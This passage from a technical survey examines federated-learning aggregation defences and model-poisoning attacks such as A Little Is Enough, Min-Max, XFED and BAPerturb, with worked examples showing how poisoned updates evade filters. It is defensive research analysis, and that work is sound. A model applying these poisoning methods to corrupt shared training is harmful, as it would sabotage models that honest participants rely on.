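The gains in the last two rows are large, but the comparison favours FoggyTrust. It used 1,000 clean root examples, 100 at each of its ten nodes, while FLTrust used only 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez split 100 examples among the nodes, FoggyTrust's accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96 to 79 per cent, below FLTrust's 95. The FLTrust baseline was also weak. Rassou and Gonzalez couldn't reproduce the 82 per cent accuracy that Cao and colleagues had reported for it on CIFAR-10 without an attack,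 and they suspect undisclosed differences in initialisation or data preparation.

Grouping the clients is also difficult. In the CIFAR-10 test the experimenters knew which class dominated each client's data, which a real server wouldn't. Grouping by geography is more realistic, and Rassou and Gonzalez tried it on wildlife photographs from cameras in the Karoo, Kruger and the Serengeti. Under the trimmed-mean attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 64 to 43 per cent and FoggyTrust's only from 65 to 60. Plain averaging was more accurate than both, with and without attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that light, weather and camera position varied so much within each region that even the local scores were unreliable.

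### RoseAgg

*RoseAgg* (2024) tries to extract a trustworthy reference from the clients' own updates, without a root dataset. It defends against targeted attacks by colluding clients. The server first limits updates that have an enlarged length or a direction too similar to other clients', two common signs of poisoning. It then extracts what the paper calls a "plausible clean ingredient" using dimension reduction, which finds a few directions that describe most of the updates. The server uses this ingredient as the reference for a credit score and averages the updates weighted by that score.

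The first step resembles FoolsGold and the last resembles FLTrust. In a simplified version of how the middle step could work, the server rescales all seven updates to length 1 and finds the line along which they mostly lie. That line runs almost exactly along the first axis, and most clients point towards its (1.00, −0.01) end, which is nearly identical to the server update assumed for FLTrust above. Scores based on this direction would be nearly the same, and the server would not need to collect any data. But the reference comes from clients, so enough attackers can move it unless the first step has already reduced their influence. *RoseAgg* reports good results against seven attacks on four datasets.

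### FLAME

*FLAME* (2021) combines hard and soft steps to remove backdoors. The server clusters the updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to the median length, and adds random noise after averaging. A backdoor can depend on small, precise changes to the parameters, which enough noise disrupts. The clustering therefore doesn't have to catch every malicious client. But noise also degrades what the model has learned from honest clients, so the server should add as little as possible. *FLAME* derives how much is needed, and the clustering and clipping reduce that amount by removing the updates with the greatest impact and limiting the rest.

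In the example, the updates from clients 1 to 4 are within 18 degrees of one another. If the server takes them as the main group and clips them to the median length of 0.92, their average before noise is (0.89, 0.05). That is 0.19 from the honest mean, closer than FLTrust's output. The server rejects client 7, but it also rejects client 5, whose influence is zero, compared with 4 per cent under FLTrust.

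### Learning the weights

All these scores come from formulas written in advance. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021) instead uses a neural network as the aggregation rule and trains it to resist various attacks. In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024), the server uses reinforcement learning to decide how to combine updates, without a root dataset.

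*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* proposes FedLAW, which minimises Σ wᵢfᵢ(θ) over both the model θ and the aggregation weights wᵢ, where fᵢ is client i's loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. With s = n − f̂ and t = 1/(n − f̂), the server must drop f̂ clients and weight the rest equally, as Multi-Krum does. A higher cap allows unequal weights, which could help when the remaining clients have too few examples of some class.

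Each round takes two exchanges with the clients:

1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to take a trial step.
2. The clients report their loss and gradient at the trial model.
3. The server raises the weight of clients whose first gradients align with the weighted average of the new ones, and lowers the weight of clients that report a high loss.
4. It keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to respect the cap and add up to 1, and takes the real step from the original model.

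Suppose that in the example all weights start equal, all clients report the same loss, and the gradients hardly change between the two models. The ranking then depends on the dot product of each client's update with the average, which is (−0.5, 0.1). Client 6, the attacker, ranks first with 4.0 and every other client's product is negative, so the server would learn to give the attacker the most weight.

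FedLAW's guarantee rules this out by assuming that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server is supposed to enforce by clipping. When client 6's update is clipped to length 1.10, the average becomes (0.49, 0.10) and client 6 ranks last. If the server keeps five clients, the fifth is client 7, at 0.20, ahead of client 5, at 0.19.

The result is so close that the reported losses would easily change it, and the clients report those losses themselves. Client 7 can claim a loss of zero, while Client 5 would probably report a high loss truthfully, because a model trained mostly on other clients' data fits Client 5's data badly.

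The paper reports that FedLAW outperforms existing rules under five attacks on two datasets, especially when clients' data differ greatly and many clients are malicious. In one run with ten clients, four of them malicious, the honest clients' weights soon stabilized while the malicious clients' weights stayed near zero. The attackers in that run sent inverted gradients, which an alignment score is well suited to detect. Each round also requires a second exchange, which makes FedLAW suitable for institutions rather than phones, although the paper argues that faster learning offsets much of the extra communication.

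## How close to the honest average can any rule stay?

On the seven updates, the geometric median was 0.12 away from the honest mean, and Krum was 0.30 away. Some error is unavoidable because the server has no way to identify the five honest clients. Theorists judge a rule by comparing its error with how much the honest clients' updates differ.

### The robustness coefficient

The usual measure is (f, κ)-robustness, from *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule has this property if its squared distance from the honest mean is never more than κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the f Byzantine clients send. Let F be the rule. For any updates x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f clients,

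‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean of the updates in S and the sum runs over S. The inequality has to hold for every such set because any of them could be the honest clients. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and lower is better.

In the example, the honest variance is 0.23. The squared error is 0.39 times that for Krum, 0.17 times for the trimmed mean, and 7.6 times for the plain average. Client 6 could raise the plain average's error without limit by sending a longer update, so the plain average has no finite κ. A low ratio in one round doesn't imply a low κ, because κ covers the worst updates that clients could send.

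*Fixing by Mixing* proves the coefficients below, assuming the server knows f. The table uses the Krum variant with one extra neighbour.

| Rule | Proved κ | n = 20, f = 4 | n = 20, f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.67 | 36 |
| Median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 36 |
| Krum | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8 | 18 |
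| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 2 |

To prove the lower bound, suppose 16 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a robust rule must output 0. But the honest clients could instead be the four that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.25 and their variance 0.1875. The output is still 0, so its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. No rule can therefore have a κ below 1/3.

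The first four rows are proven upper bounds, and the true coefficients may be lower. Krum's lead at f = 8 could therefore come more from differences in how tight the bounds are than from differences between the rules.

As the Byzantine fraction shrinks, the trimmed mean's κ shrinks in proportion, like the lower bound, but the κ of the median, the geometric median and Krum does not, as an example shows. Suppose ten honest clients send −1, ten honest clients send 1, and one attacker also sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1, because the attacker breaks the tie, so their κ is at least 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and outputs about 0.05. With one attacker among 2,001 clients and the honest clients again split evenly, the other three rules still output 1.

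### From one round to a trained model

An error in each round does not have to ruin training. Suppose every honest client computes its gradient on all its data, the curvature of the loss is at most L, and the server takes steps of size 1/L. After T rounds, the server returns the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that, at this model,

squared length of the honest gradient ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T,

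where ℓ₀ is the honest clients' average loss at the start and ℓ* is the lowest value it can take. The second term vanishes as training goes on, while the first stays however long the server trains.

No method can beat a floor of order (f/n)G². *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) restates an earlier result by Allouah and others that the floor is at least (G²/4) · f/(n − 2f). With four attackers among 20 clients, that bound is G²/12. The trimmed mean's guarantee for the same federation is 10.7G², about 128 times as large. Theorists still call the trimmed mean order-optimal because both figures shrink in proportion to f/n when few clients are Byzantine.

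For small federations, the theorem can hold even if training makes no progress. If the seven updates are gradients, G² is at least 0.23 and the trimmed mean's κ is 6.67, so the theorem guarantees only that the squared gradient will fall to about 6, and it is already 0.69.

Neither limit depends on how much the attackers know or how large their updates are. If the honest clients all had the same data, their gradients would be identical and G² would be zero. Any rule with a finite κ would then return exactly that gradient, whatever the attackers sent. When honest gradients differ, an attacker can imitate an honest client with unusual data, and the server can't reject the imitation without also rejecting clients like client 5. Better information helps an attacker get closer to the limit but not past it. More attackers do raise the limit, because κ grows with f.

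### When fewer than half is still too many

A constant G² has to bound the honest clients' disagreement at every possible model, which is often unrealistic. Suppose client k's loss is ½hₖw², with a different curvature hₖ for each client. The gradients are hₖw, and they move further apart without limit as w moves away from zero. Theorists therefore let the bound grow with the honest gradient, to

G² + B² · (squared length of the honest gradient).

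Under this assumption, the tolerable fraction of attackers can be well below one half. Gaucher and colleagues restate a result that no method can guarantee anything once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). This breakdown point is 1/2 when B² is 0, 1/3 when B² is 1, and 1/5 when B² is 3.

An example with 20 clients and one parameter w shows how Byzantine clients can cause a large error when they make up only a fifth of the total. Twelve honest clients have losses that don't depend on w. Four clients have losses that are lowest at w = 1,000, and another four at w = −1,000. One of these two groups is Byzantine, and the server can't tell which. If the server leaves w at zero, it is 1,000 away from the honest optimum, and if it picks the wrong group, it is 2,000 away.

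The honest clients in this example share an optimum where all their gradients are zero, so G is zero. Away from that optimum, 12 of the 16 honest gradients are zero and four are not, which makes their variance three times the square of their mean, so B² is 3. A real model could have the same problem with any parameter that matters only for rare data, because few honest clients have that data.

The floor also rises with B before the breakdown point is reached. It becomes (G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). For four attackers among 20 clients, this is G²/12 when B is zero, G²/8 when B² is 1 and G²/4 when B² is 2.

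The positive results stop much earlier, because gradient descent with a κ-robust rule has a guarantee only if κB² is below 1. With the trimmed mean's coefficient of 2.67, B² has to be below 0.375. But B² can be as high as 2r − 2, where r is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least. If r is 10, B² could be 18, and the breakdown point would be 5 per cent.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

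*Fixing by Mixing* also proposes a way to improve the weaker rules without replacing them. Before aggregating, the server makes the updates more alike:

1. For each client i, it finds the n − f updates closest to xᵢ, including xᵢ itself.
2. It replaces xᵢ with their average, yᵢ.
3. It applies a rule such as Krum to y₁, …, yₙ.

For each honest client i, the server computes yᵢ by averaging as many updates as there are honest clients, so its selection differs from the honest set by at most f swaps. Any Byzantine update it selects is at least as close to xᵢ as the honest update it displaced, which limits how far each swap can move the average. Averaged over the honest clients, the squared distance from yᵢ to the honest mean is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance.

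If the rule had coefficient κ before mixing, it has at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

afterwards. With one attacker among 100 clients, the proved coefficient for Krum falls from 6.06 to 0.57. Mixing gives all four rules the optimal order, because the new coefficient shrinks with f/n even if κ doesn't.

This benefit holds only when attackers are few. The proved bound for Krum improves only if the share of Byzantine clients is below a threshold slightly under 10 per cent. With four attackers among 20 clients, its coefficient rises from 8 to 18.

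In the seven-client example, mixing replaces the updates of clients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 with the same vector, (0.86, −0.04). Because five of the seven vectors are now identical, all four rules return that vector, which Multi-Krum had also returned. It is 0.27 from the honest mean, so mixing brings Krum slightly closer to that mean and moves the other three rules farther from it.

The experimental results are much more favourable than either calculation. *Fixing by Mixing* reports tests on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The figures are the lowest accuracy across five attacks.

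| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Training without attackers reached 98 per cent accuracy. The figures somewhat overstate how well every method would do in practice, because they give the best accuracy at any point in training, and a real server might not be able to identify that point. Mixing didn't always help. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92 per cent alone and 81 per cent with mixing.

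The theory doesn't explain these gains. For this federation, mixing raises the proved coefficient for Krum from 8.7 to 23.8, yet Krum's worst accuracy rose by 60 points. The trimmed mean gained more than 50 points even though its coefficient was already of optimal order. The paper suggests that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, might explain the trimmed mean's improvement.

### Tighter constants

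Gaucher and colleagues generalise the method. For each client i, the server combines the differences xᵢ − xⱼ with a robust sum and subtracts the result from xᵢ. If the sum leaves out the f largest differences and divides the total of the rest by n − f, this is nearest-neighbour mixing. A different robust sum halves the factor to 4f/(n − f). With four Byzantine clients among 20, this lowers the bound for Krum after mixing from 18 to 9, which is still above the 8 for Krum alone. The new bound is lower than the bound for Krum alone when up to about 18 per cent of clients are Byzantine.

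They get a lower coefficient from a version of the Huber method that sets its own radius. Starting from an estimate y, the server:

1. sorts the updates by distance from y;
2. sets the radius τ to the distance of the 2f-th farthest update;
3. clips every difference from y to length τ, adds them up and divides by n − f;
4. moves y by the result, and repeats.

With enough repetitions, the Huber method's κ approaches 2f/(n − 3f). For four attackers among 20 clients, this limit is 1, compared with 2.67 for the trimmed mean and a lower bound of 0.33. The Huber method's relative advantage narrows as f grows. With six attackers, its coefficient is 6 and the trimmed mean's is 7.9. With seven, the Huber method has no guarantee, because it requires fewer than a third of clients to be Byzantine.

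By these formulas, κ stays below 1 for the Huber method while fewer than a fifth of clients are Byzantine, and for the trimmed mean while fewer than about a ninth are. (Gaucher and colleagues put the trimmed mean's limit at about one in 25, but that figure doesn't follow from their own formula or from the original one.)

The variance in the definition of κ adds up the spread in every coordinate, so it can be very large in a model with millions of parameters. Some filters, similar in approach to DnC, improve on this with guarantees that depend only on the spread along the direction where it is greatest. That spread is much smaller than the total if honest updates vary equally in many directions. But the number of clients limits the gain. The differences among 16 honest updates span at most 15 directions, so the largest spread is at least a fifteenth of the total, however many parameters the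 model has.

### Why a fixed clipping radius has no coefficient

Centred clipping with a fixed radius is missing from the table because it has no finite κ. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a short counterexample in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*.

Suppose the radius is 1 and the server starts from 0. Sixteen honest clients send 0 and four attackers send 0.5. Every update is within the radius, so the server clips nothing and returns the plain average, 0.1. Repeating the step from 0.1 gives the same result because every update is still within the radius. The honest variance is zero, so a κ-robust rule would have to return exactly 0, which means this rule is not κ-robust for any finite κ. In general, if f of the n clients are attackers and each sends half the radius τ, they shift the result by fτ/(2n).

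The trimmed mean and Krum both return 0 here. The self-adjusting Huber method also returns 0, because the eighth-farthest update from 0 is at distance 0, which makes the radius zero.

When all the honest clients agree, clipping still stops attackers from holding the estimate more than fτ/(n − f) away from the honest value, a quarter of the radius in this federation. That limit depends on the radius, not on how closely the honest clients agree, so it gives little protection once honest gradients are much shorter than the radius. The guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for centred clipping avoids this problem by tying the radius to the variance of the honest updates, but Gaucher and colleagues point out that the server can't compute that variance.

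### Staying inside a ball

A different kind of guarantee restricts where the output may lie. The classic version in distributed computing requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Since any n − f clients could be the honest ones, the output has to lie in the convex hull of every group of n − f updates.

If three clients send two-dimensional updates and one of them is an attacker, no rule can guarantee an output within the convex hull of the honest updates. Any two clients could be the honest ones, so the output would have to lie in the hull of every pair. The hull of two updates is the line segment between them, and the three segments can form a triangle, where no point lies on all three sides. In d dimensions, the server needs more than (d + 1)f clients to tolerate f attackers, so a model with a million parameters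 would need over a million clients to tolerate one attacker.

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević et al., 2026) replaces the hull with the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. This works for the triangle because the three balls are the disks that have the triangle's sides as diameters, and these always share at least one point.

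With more attackers, the exact version can fail as well. For example, suppose three circles of radius 1 touch one another, with two clients at each of the three touching points and one more on the far side of each circle. Each circle then has five of the nine clients on it. If four clients are Byzantine, any of these three groups of five could be the honest one, and no point lies inside all three circles. The best compromise is the middle of the gap between the circles, 1.15 from each centre.

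Cambus and colleagues therefore let the output lie in a ball c times as large. As long as most clients are honest, any two groups of n − f share a client, so any two balls overlap, which keeps the gaps small. They prove that some c below √2 is always enough. For k + 1 balls with no common point, their bound simplifies to √(2k/(k + 1)), which is 1.15 for three balls, 1.22 for four, and approaches 1.41 as the number of balls grows.

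The rule that achieves this must compute a ball for every group of n − f clients. With four attackers among 20 clients there are 4,845 groups, and with 20 among 100 there are about 5 × 10²⁰. More familiar rules have weaker factors. For four attackers among 20 clients, Cambus and colleagues' formulas give 2.67 for the geometric median and 4.33 for the medoid, which is the client update with the smallest total distance to the others. Averaging the group of n − f updates with the smallest diameter gives 1.5, but finding that group also requires searching through groups.

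The guarantee is also fairly loose. In the example, the smallest circle around the five honest updates has centre (0.65, 0.40) and radius 0.67. Even the factor of 1.15 allows an output of (−0.1, 0.2), which points about 101 degrees away from the honest mean.

A single honest client can make the ball much larger. If 99 honest clients send 0 and one sends 10, their variance is about 1, and a rule with κ = 1 stays within about 1 of the mean. The ball has radius 5, so enlarging the radius by a factor of √2 allows any output from about −2 to 12. The ball rules out absurd outputs without assumptions about the data, but κ is more informative about how well the model will train.

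### Noise, memory and momentum

The training guarantee above assumed exact gradients. In practice, a client usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, which adds noise with variance σ². This noise makes honest clients look more different than they are, and a rule that handles each round separately can't distinguish the noise from real differences. For such rules, the analysis by Xu and colleagues includes an error of 2κ(σ² + G²) that doesn't vanish with time.

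Attackers can hide small shifts in the noise and let them add up over many rounds. Suppose four attackers among 20 clients shift their updates by one standard deviation of the noise, always in the same direction. No single round looks suspicious. If the server accepts all the updates, the shift moves the average by 0.2 standard deviations per round, or 20 after 100 rounds. The random noise in the averages partly cancels and adds up to only about 2. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that such coordination across rounds can defeat rules that ignore history, even when all honest clients draw from the same data.

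Their remedy is to have each client send a running average instead of its latest gradient. With gradient gₜ and momentum parameter β, client k sends

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ.

If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance in mₜ settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times σ², which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. At β = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.07σ, so a shift of σ, which used to look ordinary, is now 14 standard deviations from the honest mean. To stay hidden, the attackers would have to make the shift about 14 times smaller.

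A running average also includes gradients from older models, so the model mustn't move far in the meantime. In the version that *Fixing by Mixing* analyses, longer training uses smaller steps, and smaller steps allow a β closer to 1. The σ² terms then shrink to zero as training gets longer, but an error of 36κG², averaged over the random batches, remains. Momentum can't remove this error because it comes from differences between clients' data, which don't average out over rounds.

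Client momentum requires every client to keep its running average between rounds. This is easy for a hospital but of little use to a phone that takes part once. Xu and colleagues therefore apply momentum at the server, after aggregation, so clients don't need to store anything between rounds. On CIFAR-10, with similar data on every client and 20 or 30 per cent of clients Byzantine, their method reached 80 per cent of its peak accuracy in at least 24 per cent less time than the next fastest method.

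Server momentum speeds up training but doesn't make the rule more robust. The server applies it after the attackers' shift has entered the aggregate, and averaging over rounds can't cancel a shift that always points the same way. In Xu and colleagues' bound, with β = 0.9 and the same step size, the error from the starting point shrinks by a factor of 10, while the error from noise and attacks grows by a factor of 172. A smaller step would offset some of that growth.

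## How do poisoned updates stay inside the region?

The server gives full or nearly full weight to any update inside the trusted region, so an attacker looks for the most harmful update that the server will still accept. Different attacks exploit the region's width, the rule that defines it, or the way it carries over from one round to the next.

### Hiding among honest updates

The attack A Little Is Enough (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits the differences between honest updates. According to *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), the attackers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate, then all send the mean shifted by at most one standard deviation.

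A distance test can't pick out an update shifted from the honest mean by one standard deviation in every coordinate. The squared standard deviations sum to the total variance of the honest updates, so the shifted update is exactly as far from the mean as a typical (root-mean-square) honest update. In the seven-client example that distance is 0.47, while honest client 5 is 0.91 away. If clients 6 and 7 both shift down by one standard deviation in each coordinate, they send (0.48, −0.13). Multi-Krum with f̂ = 2 then keeps clients 1 to 4 and one attacker, and discards client 5.

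The median can fail too, even when attackers are a minority. Suppose five of eleven clients are Byzantine, and one of the six honest clients has an unusually low value in some coordinate. If the attackers all send a value between that one and the other five honest values, the outlier and the attackers fill the lowest six positions, so the median is the attackers' value.

Each shift is small, so the harm comes from repeating it, and client momentum helps only against the part hidden in noise.

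### Short updates that point backwards

Inner-product manipulation is named for the inner product of the server's step and the honest mean, which attackers try to make negative. When it is negative, the model moves against the direction that honest clients want. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the attackers as sending the honest mean reversed and multiplied by a factor ε. Under plain averaging, the step reverses only if ε exceeds the ratio of honest clients to attackers, which is 2.5 in the seven-client example.

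A small ε can work better against a filter. Suppose every honest update has a shared part of length 0.1 and a private part of length 1, with all the private parts at right angles to one another and to the shared part. Honest updates are then 1.41 apart. If the attackers all send the shared part reversed, with length 0.05, their updates are identical to one another and only 1.01 from each honest update. Krum would select one of them because it has the closest neighbours, and the model would take a small step backwards. Norm clipping doesn't help, since the poisoned updates are the shortest the server receives.

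### As far as the rule allows

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can exploit its weakness. Fang and others published attacks of this kind in 2020. Against Krum, the attackers push one update as far as they can against the direction of honest training while Krum still selects it, and they place their other updates close by to lower that update's score.

Attackers can shift the trimmed mean even when the server drops their values. When both attackers in the example sent −8 for the first coordinate, the server dropped those values along with the two highest honest ones, which lowered the result from 0.80 to 0.63. Values just below 0.2, the lowest honest value, would have the same effect and look much less unusual.

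Min-Max and Min-Sum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced in the same 2021 paper as DnC, don't require the attackers to know the rule. They rely on a limit that most distance-based filters have to respect if they are to keep honest clients. For Min-Max, a poisoned update a must satisfy

max ‖a − xⱼ‖ ≤ max ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖,

where xⱼ and xₖ range over the honest updates. In words, a is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum replaces this with a limit on the sum of squared distances from a to the honest updates, which must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest client. In both cases the attackers choose a direction and go as far along it as the limit permits.

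In the example, honest clients 3 and 5 are farthest apart, at a distance of 1.35. Attackers who move straight backwards from the honest mean can therefore reach (−0.25, −0.07), which points in the opposite direction to the mean and is about 30 per cent as long. If both attackers send this update, each has a Krum score of 2.25, compared with 3.11 for client 5. Multi-Krum accepts one of the reversed updates and rejects client 5.

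Client 5 is honest, but its unusual data also widens the limit almost fourfold for every client, including the attackers. The largest distance among clients 1 to 4 is 0.36. If those were the only honest clients, the attackers could send nothing farther back than (0.77, 0.04), which is nearly harmless.

### Attacks that build up over rounds

Some attacks exploit information the server keeps from earlier rounds, such as the centre in centred clipping. One such attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, pushes partly at right angles to the clients' accumulated momentum instead of directly against it. Yue and colleagues found that centred clipping failed completely against this attack on all three of their tasks.

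In PoisonedFL (2025), fake clients push the global model in a consistent direction throughout training, because an attacker who picks a new direction each round partly undoes earlier work. The attacker needs only the global models that the server sends out.

Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. They used 10,000 clients, sampled 1 per cent of them per round, and made 20 per cent of the participants malicious. The attack reduced accuracy by 62 percentage points with the trimmed mean and 41 with Multi-Krum, but by less than 5 points each with SignGuard and FLAME.

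### Attackers who never communicate

Most of these attacks need coordination. An attacker controlling 20 per cent of a million phones would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact, which Mouri and colleagues argue is expensive and easy to detect. In their attack, XFED, the compromised devices share a goal but exchange no information. Each one computes an honest update from its own data, then shifts it in the opposite direction. It limits the size of the shift based on how much the global model has changed between recent rounds, which every participant can see. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the aggregation rule or any other client's update.

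These are the accuracy losses, in percentage points, from the stronger of two versions of XFED when 20 per cent of clients are malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was about 95 per cent on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and about 74 per cent on Purchase-100.

| Rule | MNIST, 100 clients | Purchase-100, 100 clients | Purchase-100, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.4 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
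| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

SignGuard did about as badly as plain averaging, and so did FLAME in two of the three settings. Multi-Krum lost more than twice as much in the large federation as in the small one, and sampling may be part of the reason. If the server draws 100 clients a round from a population that is 20 per cent malicious, it gets more than 20 attackers in about 44 per cent of rounds, so assuming f̂ = 20 is often too low. FLTrust was the only rule with small losses in every setting, and it had 100 clean examples at the server.

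The attackers' lack of communication may matter less than it seems, because the main tests gave all clients similar data, apart from one dataset of phone-sensor readings. When clients have similar data, their honest updates point in similar directions, so attackers who each reverse their own honest update will largely agree without coordinating. However, the attack was about as effective when Mouri and colleagues made clients' data more uneven.

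In one check on MNIST, moderate pushes seemed to do the most harm, but filtering can't fully explain this. When the attackers pushed far harder than recommended, the loss fell from 79 points to 2 under FLAME and from 81 to 5 under SignGuard, but it also fell from 81 to 10 under plain averaging, which filters nothing.

Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as discarding updates that are too far from the global model, and don't mention that it clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. If they tested that simplified version, its collapse is weak evidence about how the full method would perform.

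The comparison with older attacks also looks unreliable. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the listed losses from Min-Max, the Fang attack and A Little Is Enough are identical to two decimal places for two different neural networks. This happens with plain averaging, the median and Multi-Krum. Someone probably copied one set of figures from the other. XFED's results differ between the networks, so they aren't affected, but the error weakens the claim that XFED beats its predecessors.

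### BAPerturb

Zhao and colleagues designed their attack, BAPerturb, around the three types of boundary. The attackers treat the previous global update as the region's centre and choose a starting update that the server should accept. If the boundary is hard, they choose one near the edge of the region. They then slightly change the update's angle or the signs of some coordinates. Repeating this in a similar direction every round gradually moves the global model, and the region moves with it.

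Zhao and colleagues compared BAPerturb with six older attacks against 13 aggregation rules, including undefended FedAvg. They used 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, and sampled 10 per cent of them in each of 2,000 rounds. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 90 per cent.

| Rule | Type, according to Zhao and colleagues | Error under BAPerturb | Highest error under an older attack |
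|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | soft | 90% | 90% |
| FLAME | soft | 18% | 77% |
| RLR | soft | 90% | 90% |
| RoseAgg | semi-soft | 20% | 44% |
| FoolsGold | semi-soft | 90% | 27% |
| Multi-Krum | hard | 46% | 90% |
| SignGuard | hard | 79% | 89% |
| Median | hard | 84% | 78% |
| DnC | hard | 85% | 57% |
| Trimmed mean | hard | 90% | 74% |
| Geometric median | hard | 90% | 90% |
| Bulyan | hard | 90% | 85% |
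| FLDetector | hard | 90% | 90% |

Under BAPerturb, six defended rules did no better than guessing. The type of boundary doesn't predict which ones. FoolsGold and RoseAgg are both semi-soft in this scheme, but FoolsGold failed while RoseAgg withstood the attack. FLAME and RLR are both soft and differ just as much. Hard rules range from 46 to 90 per cent.

What a filtering rule compares seems to help explain which poisoned updates it accepts. FoolsGold penalises the nearly identical updates that colluding clients send in several of the older attacks. BAPerturb gives each attacker its own starting point, so the attackers' updates may not be similar enough for FoolsGold to penalise.

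A rule's error under one attack is also a poor guide to its error under another. FLAME had the lowest error under BAPerturb, but its error reached 77 per cent under FedPerturb, which changes only a small number of well-chosen parameters. Multi-Krum's error was 46 per cent under BAPerturb, 83 per cent under A Little Is Enough and 90 per cent under Min-Max. BAPerturb was the most damaging attack against five of the 13 rules and tied for most damaging against another four. RoseAgg had the lowest worst-case error across all seven attacks, at 44 per cent.

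On Fashion-MNIST, seven of the defended rules had higher error under BAPerturb than FedAvg, which has no defence. FedAvg's error was 32 per cent, compared with 50 for the trimmed mean, 72 for the geometric median and 85 for Bulyan. This fits the way the attack works, because when a server accepts poisoned updates and rejects honest ones, the poisoned updates make up a larger share of what remains than they would in a plain average.

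### How far to trust the BAPerturb figures

The most serious omission is the fraction of devices the attacker controls in the main results, since Zhao and colleagues say only that it is less than half. Bulyan's guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be Byzantine, so its 90 per cent error might show that the attack defeats Bulyan, or only that there were more attackers than its guarantee allows. The results also can't be compared with XFED's, which are for 20 per cent of clients being attackers.

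The reported results include no repeated runs or measure of variation, and some look erratic. On CIFAR-10, the median's error was 11 per cent under Min-Max and 75 per cent under Min-Sum, although the two attacks differ only in how they limit distance. Repeated runs would show whether that gap is real.

The measure of success is one minus the accuracy of the attacked model, so it includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. FLAME's error was 14 or 15 per cent under five of the older attacks and 18 per cent under BAPerturb, which suggests that BAPerturb added only about three points. Mouri and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting accuracy under attack from accuracy without an attack. Zhao and colleagues also report that BAPerturb made the geometric median 72 times worse on MNIST than it was without an attack. The error reached 88 per cent, but the ratio is so large mainly because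 the error without an attack was only about 1 per cent.

It is also unclear how much the clients' data differed. Zhao and colleagues divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter β, which is a standard method. A small β normally gives each client data from only a few classes for the most part, and a larger β makes the clients' data more alike. They state the opposite, and they give a range for β of 0 to 1 instead of the value used for the main results. The mistake may be only in the description, but the split matters because the differences between honest clients largely determine how far a poisoned update can deviate without being filtered out.

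Because so much is missing, the exact ranking of the rules means little. The wide differences within each type of boundary are harder to dismiss because they all come from the same experiment.

### Boundaries that move

Most of the rules that Zhao and colleagues test already move their boundaries during training. Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and DnC all draw a new region every round from that round's updates. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks succeed because boundaries are static, and suggest that servers monitor and adjust them. Moving a boundary helps only if attackers can't easily steer or predict it, but the attackers' own updates help determine where the region goes, and the Min-Max attack takes its limit directly from the current spread of honest updates.

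Yue and colleagues tried to make the server less predictable by combining several rules. In one version, the server runs all of them each round and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 clean examples. In the other, which needs no clean data, the server passes their results to a final rule, FreqFed, which clusters updates after removing fine detail that could be noise. The tests used 30 clients and three tasks, with attackers who switched tactics between rounds or split into two groups.

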